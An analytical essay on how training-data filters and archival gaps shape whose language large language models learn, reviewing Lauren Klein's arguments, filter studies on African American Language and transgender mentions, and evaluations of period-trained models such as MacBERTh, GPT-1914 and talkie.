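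Part of the gap between women and men reflects the list's purpose, because among Western women, the occupation that the list and similar filters removed most often was pornographic actor. A quality filter trained on pages linked from Reddit had the opposite effect, removing 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. These results complicate Klein's account by showing that different filters disadvantage different people, but they don't refute it, since an article about a woman may well be by a man. Quality filters were also poor at removing abuse. One trained on Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had classed as harmful.

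*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined mentions of transgender people, whom the earlier studies had hardly covered. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender ones. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters had flagged. That percentage can't be generalized to all filtered text, because there were only two readers and the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

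Deas and colleagues ran the most direct test of Klein's claim about Black English. Of the 16 filters they ran on web text, 13 scored African American Language lower than what they call White Mainstream English. They also searched 12 corpora for African American Language, using the same weak program as before. In C4 they counted 447,032 pages containing it without the blocklist and 280,604 with the blocklist, a loss of 37%. Even the larger number is only 0.11% of the corpus, so removing the blocklist would leave African American Language almost as rare.

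The text that remains often represents the language poorly. The three readers found its features in some C4 texts, and they judged 51% of those unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that 51% didn't seem to come from a human, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated Black speech.

### What developers do now

Blocklists that remove a whole page for one word seem to have become less common. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a large open corpus whose builders adopted most of the C4 rules they tested. The word list is not among the rules they name. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) explains that FineWeb and the corpus for Meta's Llama 3 instead exclude websites by address. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully documented model whose developers drop pages with banned words in their addresses. Profanity filters are still in use, though. *From Data to Device* (2026) presents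 a German-first model for phones and uses a profanity filter that removes about 1% of the pages that reach it.

Quality classifiers, on the other hand, are now widely used because they improve results on standard tests. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several ways of choosing text and found a simple quality classifier the most effective. Some newer classifiers select for educational value. *Apertus* (2025) presents an open model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen this way. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's pages, the lowest share in any corpus they searched. Developers who no longer use the word list may therefore end up with less of this language than C4 had.

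For many commercial models, nobody outside the company can tell whose language the training text contains. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that disclosure had improved at first and then declined. They found no mention of any method of filtering harmful text in the reports they read on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

### Gaps that no filter made

Klein extends her claim to historical collections, where the losses happened long before anyone wrote a filter. HathiTrust, a digital library of millions of scanned volumes, draws on the holdings of major research libraries, a few of which supplied a large part of it. It therefore reflects what their librarians chose to buy and keep, and a cheap novel that none of them wanted is missing even if many people read it.

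The archive of slavery has deeper gaps, which Johnson calls "null values". The term comes from databases, where a null marks an entry whose value nobody knows, unlike a zero, which is a known quantity. Suppose an estate inventory records forty enslaved people but names only twenty-five. A historian who compiles a list of names will have twenty-five entries. Adding the other fifteen people, with a null for each name, keeps all forty in the list and shows that the inventory left fifteen of them unnamed.

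Pretraining has no equivalent. It reduces the model's average error on the words in the corpus, and a memoir that nobody could write contributes nothing to that average. The model may learn from historians' books that such memoirs are missing, but it has no placeholder for what they would have contained.

Klein cites the literary scholar Katherine Bode's 2020 article "Why You Can't Model Away Bias", which disputes that statistics can correct for such gaps. Broadly, Bode argues that digital collections result from particular histories of collecting and digitizing, so a model of the surviving texts cannot by itself show how they relate to the literature that once existed.

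Survey researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it, and scholars can do the same with a collection of texts. If women wrote 40% of a period's novels but only 20% of those in a collection, a scholar can count each of the women's novels twice and give the men's less weight. But the scholar must know the 40% figure and assume that the surviving novels resemble the lost ones. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of a group that has no texts in the collection.

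The size of LLMs adds to the problem for historians, because a model restricted to one period may not have enough text to learn from. Klein's example is MacBERTh, a model trained on English from 1450 to 1950. Historians would not treat that span as a single period, since it includes both the Wars of the Roses and the Second World War.

### How far better selection could help

The opposing argument is that people made these corpora and can make better ones. Dodge and colleagues give it some support. Across C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera. A developer can therefore change a bias by changing the sources, although the researchers doubt that anyone could control many biases at once this way.

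Gururangan and colleagues recommend seeking out writers and genres that current corpora lack, testing whose writing a filter excludes, and perhaps abandoning the idea of a general-purpose corpus. Developers also have a self-interested reason to filter less strictly. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared models trained on equal amounts of text filtered with varying strictness and found that too much filtering made them worse at some tasks.

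Careful selection can also repeat the problem. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch corpus built mostly from curated and moderated sources, in the hope of reducing bias and offensive content. This should keep out a good deal of abuse, but curated text tends to come from institutions and professional writers, and quality filters already favor their prose. Selecting it can therefore narrow the range of people whose language the corpus contains.

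Selecting different text works best where the missing text already exists. Dropping C4's blocklist would restore about 166,000 pages that the program classifies as African American Language, though Deas and colleagues' readers judged more of the unfiltered text inappropriate for a model to produce. Everyday speech is harder to obtain. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of African American conversation higher than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online. A developer would have to record people or obtain existing recordings.

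Developers should ask the speakers what they want, which may not be what the developers have in mind. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather keep their writing out of training data. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand African American Language, but adding more of it to a corpus doesn't guarantee that a model will understand it without also imitating it.

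## Klein's later position: small models, curated collections and community control

Asking speakers what they want is close to what Klein later proposed. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) apply the seven principles of their book to AI research and suggest two possible additions, on the environment and on consent. They cite the essay for one point, that AI projects that serve justice may be rare because LLMs need so much data that they leave no room for small-data approaches. They want "the space to reject the use of AI if desired or required", but they don't ask everyone to give up on AI.

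The environmental principle extends what Bender and colleagues wrote about the Maldives. AI seems likely to benefit wealthy users in the Global North while doing more of its damage in the Global South. On consent, Klein and D'Ignazio start from Planned Parenthood's definition of sexual consent as freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They note feminist objections that such definitions are too individual, and look for a collective form that could also cover training data. Reversibility is the difficult condition for an LLM to meet, because deleting someone's blog from a corpus doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it, and retraining is expensive.

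The paper's most convincing example is a small project to find news reports of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. D'Ignazio worked on a program for this with activists across the Americas who record these killings. The activists did not want to automate the work fully. They thought no single definition of feminicide would fit everywhere, and they saw their work as a way of honoring the women killed. Human rights groups in many places now use the program. Klein and D'Ignazio concede that this kind of collaboration gets harder with LLMs, because whoever has the data and computing power pretrains the model before anyone else can take part.

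### Present harms and "future hypothetical harm"

Klein and D'Ignazio also contrast two groups who warn about AI. People in positions of power, they write, warn of "future hypothetical harm", such as robots developing nuclear weapons, while women, queer people and people of color with equal technical expertise point to harms that AI is causing now. They mention the "AI pause" letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, only for the skewed gender balance of its signers. That is a fair complaint about who gets heard, but it doesn't affect whether a pause was a good idea. A pause is also a kind of refusal, so it is a little odd that they don't compare it with the refusals Klein had praised in the essay.

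Klein and D'Ignazio support the contrast with the case of LAION, which publishes large collections of captioned images. Research teams led by Black women first documented racist, misogynist and pornographic material in these collections. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, LAION took notice and withdrew the collections only after white researchers at Stanford had repeated the work. But calling a harm hypothetical doesn't show that it is unlikely, and the argument for preparing against it doesn't depend on who makes it.

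### Eight provocations and their revision

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, address AI researchers directly. Klein and seven co-authors, among them Jessica Marie Johnson, posted the first version in February 2025 and a revised one in January 2026. Johnson (2026), in a post also titled *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, explains that the revision adds steps for researchers who want to act on the paper's eight claims. Four of the claims bear on the essay's question:

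| Claim | Step added in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can never be "representative" | Give up the search for a representative dataset, and acknowledge the perspectives in every dataset and model |
| Bigger models are not always better models | Ask first whether a small model might suit the task better, and if so, involve experts in the subject |
| Openness is not an easy fix | Ask whose knowledge the data or model represents, whether you have authority to use it, and whether harm might follow |
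| Limited access to computing enables corporate capture | Identify your own role in capitalism, and ask how to build futures that benefit more than the rich few |

Johnson lists the revised paper as a preprint. Its first page names the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Montreal but has a placeholder for the publication number, so the paper seems to have been submitted but not yet formally published.

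The first claim is stronger than it needs to be. A random sample from a complete run of one newspaper represents that newspaper well. Nobody can sample a whole culture this way, because there is no complete list of what its members said and wrote, and Klein and colleagues are right that unequal power shaped what survives. But corpora can still differ in whom they leave out and by how much, as Klein herself found in her work with Lucy on website filters.

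Klein and colleagues see a conflict over openness. Leaving copyrighted books out of a corpus protects their writers, but it also prevents later scholars from using the model to study those writers. People who put work on the open web haven't necessarily agreed to every use of it. Fan fiction writers, for example, publish there and still expect privacy within a close community. Klein and colleagues tell researchers to change course if they lack authority to use the material and their work might do harm. This is workable for living writers, but nobody can ask the people whom an enslaver listed in an inventory. Klein and colleagues want researchers to handle such cases carefully and with a community, but this leaves open who may speak for the dead.

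The step on computing is the least practical of the four, since identifying their role in capitalism does not give scholars the processors they lack. Klein and D'Ignazio had imagined AI systems that taxpayers fund and citizens help design. According to the later paper, universities and even governments cannot compete with the largest firms. The paper closes with more concrete advice, which is that AI researchers should involve humanities scholars from the start of a project, name them as co-authors, and include funding for their time, students and staff in grants.

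Klein and her co-authors softened their claim about size. They first wrote that more scale "no longer" brought more accuracy, and in the second version that it "may not". They also removed a remark calling general intelligence a "fool's errand", but they still describe the goal of one universal source of intelligence as "a fraught endeavor", because no one can have complete knowledge of human experience. They conclude that smaller models with carefully chosen datasets are the clearest alternative. Their premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether a small model has more accurate information about, say, Irish migration than a large one, which has to be tested.

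The paper gives three examples of such work, two of which start from an LLM that somebody else pretrained. Giselle Gonzalez Garcia and Christian Weilbach customized one for research on Irish migration. Miguel Escobar Varela is fine-tuning SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, to transcribe a century of Malay newspapers. The difficulty about fine-tuning that Klein raised in the essay therefore applies to both projects. In the third, Underwood and collaborators train a model from scratch on nineteenth-century English.

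### Models trained only on old text

Historical research is a good test of this advice because historians have both curated collections and definite questions. Klein had criticized the 1450 to 1950 span of MacBERTh, but the model is small. It uses the base design of Google's BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, roughly 1/1,600 as many as GPT-3. Manjavacas and Fonteyn (2021) trained it on about 3.9 billion words and compared it with ordinary BERT and with TuringBERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained further on text from 1760 to 1900.

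In one test, the models had to match quotations from the *Oxford English Dictionary* to the right sense of a word. MacBERTh was right 42.3% of the time, ordinary BERT 36.0% and TuringBERT 34.8%, so training from scratch did better than adapting a modern model. On a related test, MacBERTh's advantage was generally larger for quotations from before 1700, a period that TuringBERT's extra text did not cover. The long span of MacBERTh's training text is therefore useful to someone studying how words change, but less useful to a historian of the 1850s, who can't tell which century a given association comes from.

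Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared three ways of getting a model to write like the years 1905 to 1914. They gave GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, one or twenty passages from the period and asked it to continue in the same style. They fine-tuned a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on about two thousand passages. They also used GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. A separate program then estimated when each continuation had been written, and the researchers measured how far these dates diverged from those it gave to genuine passages, with zero meaning no difference:

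- GPT-4o with one example: 0.310
- GPT-4o with twenty examples: 0.350
- GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning: 0.002
- GPT-1914: 0.006

Prompting failed, and more examples didn't help. Fine-tuning seemed to work very well, but the program evaluating the results judged only how old a passage seemed, and a passage can sound old while containing modern ideas. The researchers therefore chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers at the time often blamed on a fungus rather than poor nutrition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on these passages, then showed expert readers one genuine answer to a question alongside three from models. Readers picked the genuine passage as authentic 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

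Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating the past reliably may require pretraining on text from the period. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it shows that readers can often detect a fine-tuned model, but those readers never judged GPT-1914, whose continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's. The argument for GPT-1914 is that it can't repeat ideas from after 1914 because its training data contains none. Fine-tuning on about 200 passages cost $29.50, while training GPT-1914 cost an estimated $1,440.

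Since then, several teams have built larger period models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, surveys some of them. The size of a corpus is usually given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Model | Period of the text | Parameters | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERTh (2021) | 1450–1950 | about 110 million | 3.9 billion words |
| GPT-1914 (2025) | 1880–1914 | 774 million | 26.5 billion tokens |
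| Ranke-4B (2025) | Up to a cutoff between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM (2026) | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie (2026) | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that their model learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the postwar division of Germany, probably because later introductions and wrongly dated documents got past their filter. They also used Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with TypewriterLM. When they taught it to follow instructions, the example answers could contain only words from the historical source, plus a short list of words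 such as "the" and "this", but they still used Claude to write the instructions for the first thousand examples.

Levine and colleagues also give some support to Klein's case for patient work on collections. The software that converts scanned pages of old books into text makes many mistakes. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on this raw output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%.

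People find it hard to judge whether any of these models sounds right. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on text from 1800 to 1875 and tested two humanities scholars, who each mistook about 40% of the genuine Victorian excerpts for machine writing. This result is better evidence about readers than about the model. Larger modern models also predicted unseen Victorian prose better than TimeCapsule did, which is evidence against the idea that training on a period corpus always works better.

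### General capability and fitness for a historical question

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and most specify who is answering and when. One question is how the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have described, in 1922, the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu himself gave Indians much of the credit. A wrong answer from an 1882 colonial report credits Macaulay, so knowing the period isn't enough to answer correctly.

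The first way of scoring looks at how much probability a model gives to the genuine answer compared with false or anachronistic ones. It needs a model whose probabilities researchers can inspect, which usually rules out commercial models. These are the shares of questions on which each model preferred a genuine answer:

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing for a given context |
|---|---|---|
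| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| talkie's twin, trained on the modern web | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8% | 8.8% |

The comparison with the twin is the cleanest because talkie's makers gave both models the same design and amount of computing. Training on different text gave talkie more than double the twin's score on filling gaps. The largest model in the table, with more than five times talkie's parameters, came last. On this task, Klein and her co-authors are right that a smaller model trained on suitable text does better. Part of talkie's lead comes from style, though, since modern models tend to assign a higher probability to modern phrasing even when its content is wrong.

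The second way is to let models write freely. For the hardest questions, a Claude model compares an answer with genuine and false ones, two at a time. The researchers then estimate a strength s for every answer such that

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

and rescale the strengths so that a genuine answer averages 90 points out of 100. On writing for a given context, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, while talkie's chat version scored 32.9. Each ten points of difference between two models adds about five percentage points to the chance, starting from 50%, that a human reader will prefer the higher scorer's answer.

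Large commercial models are much better at producing one plausible answer, but they still tend toward caricature. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and their women can be exaggeratedly pious. Underwood and colleagues think such models may improve by reviewing their mistakes, since they can often recognize them. They also point out that a historian may need something other than a good imitation. For example, a historian could use a model to measure how probable a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book would be in different decades, countries and genres. That requires an open model with trustworthy probabilities, and none of the models they tested was good enough yet.

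OpenAI's models have meanwhile kept improving at the benchmark's easier tasks. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 65.0, GPT-5.6 92.3 and GPT-6 Astra 96.1. On filling gaps, they scored 35.0, 91.0 and 93.0. These gains make it hard to argue that newer LLMs have stopped becoming more accurate, so it was wise to drop "no longer" in the January revision. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from size.

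Writing for a historical context is harder. Scores rose by 18 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by another 28 to GPT-5.6. Underwood and colleagues suggest this may be because newer models reason before they answer. GPT-6 Astra brought no further improvement on this benchmark. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score for such writing from 44.0 to 53.8 but lowered its score for filling gaps from 65.6 to 38.9.

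"Small" is also a relative term. Talkie has more than a hundred times as many parameters as MacBERTh. In April 2026 its makers were already training a model at the level of GPT-3, and they estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. The people who build period models want both better text and bigger models, and they don't seem to think they have to choose between them.

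### Who leads, who pays and who owns the text

The essay's questions about control remain open. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, probably comes closest to co-liberation. To help revive the Māori language, it is training a system that turns speech into text, a project Klein and D'Ignazio describe as Indigenous-led. Klein and colleagues praise the license it developed to keep the model and its training data under Māori control. Neither paper mentions who paid for the project, and a speech recognizer needs far less training data than an LLM. The project is therefore good evidence that a community can own a useful model of its language, but not that it could own something like GPT-3.

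BLOOM, an open LLM from 2022, is the opposite case, which Klein and D'Ignazio cite as an attempt to train a fully documented LLM openly and collaboratively. Hugging Face coordinated more than a thousand volunteer researchers, who trained a model slightly larger than GPT-3 on a French public supercomputer. Public money removed the cost barrier, as Klein had hoped in the essay that it might, but no community owned the corpus, which covered 46 human languages.

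The period models are open to varying degrees. Luo and colleagues, who work at universities in Canada, Britain and Australia, released both TypewriterLM and its corpus. Nearly 98% of the text comes from Harvard Library's digitized books. Copyright no longer restricts these books, but librarians and publishers decided what the collection would contain, and the people described in it had little say. Anyone may use talkie's parameters, but in April Willison (2026) was still hoping, in *Introducing talkie*, that its makers would release the training text. Talkie's makers thank Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for money and computing, so talkie, the best period model in the likelihood test, depended partly on an AI company.

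Philanthropy also funded Chronologic. Its main funder was the Humanities and AI Virtual Institute, a program of Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with Wendy Schmidt. Schmidt Sciences' *Lauren Klein* page lists her under the same program but doesn't specify what her place in it funds.

GPT-1914 relied less on private money. Its makers used books from HathiTrust's research center and computers funded by the US National Science Foundation. HathiTrust also lets scholars analyze copyrighted books in a secure computing environment. Klein and colleagues report that this environment will close at the end of 2026.
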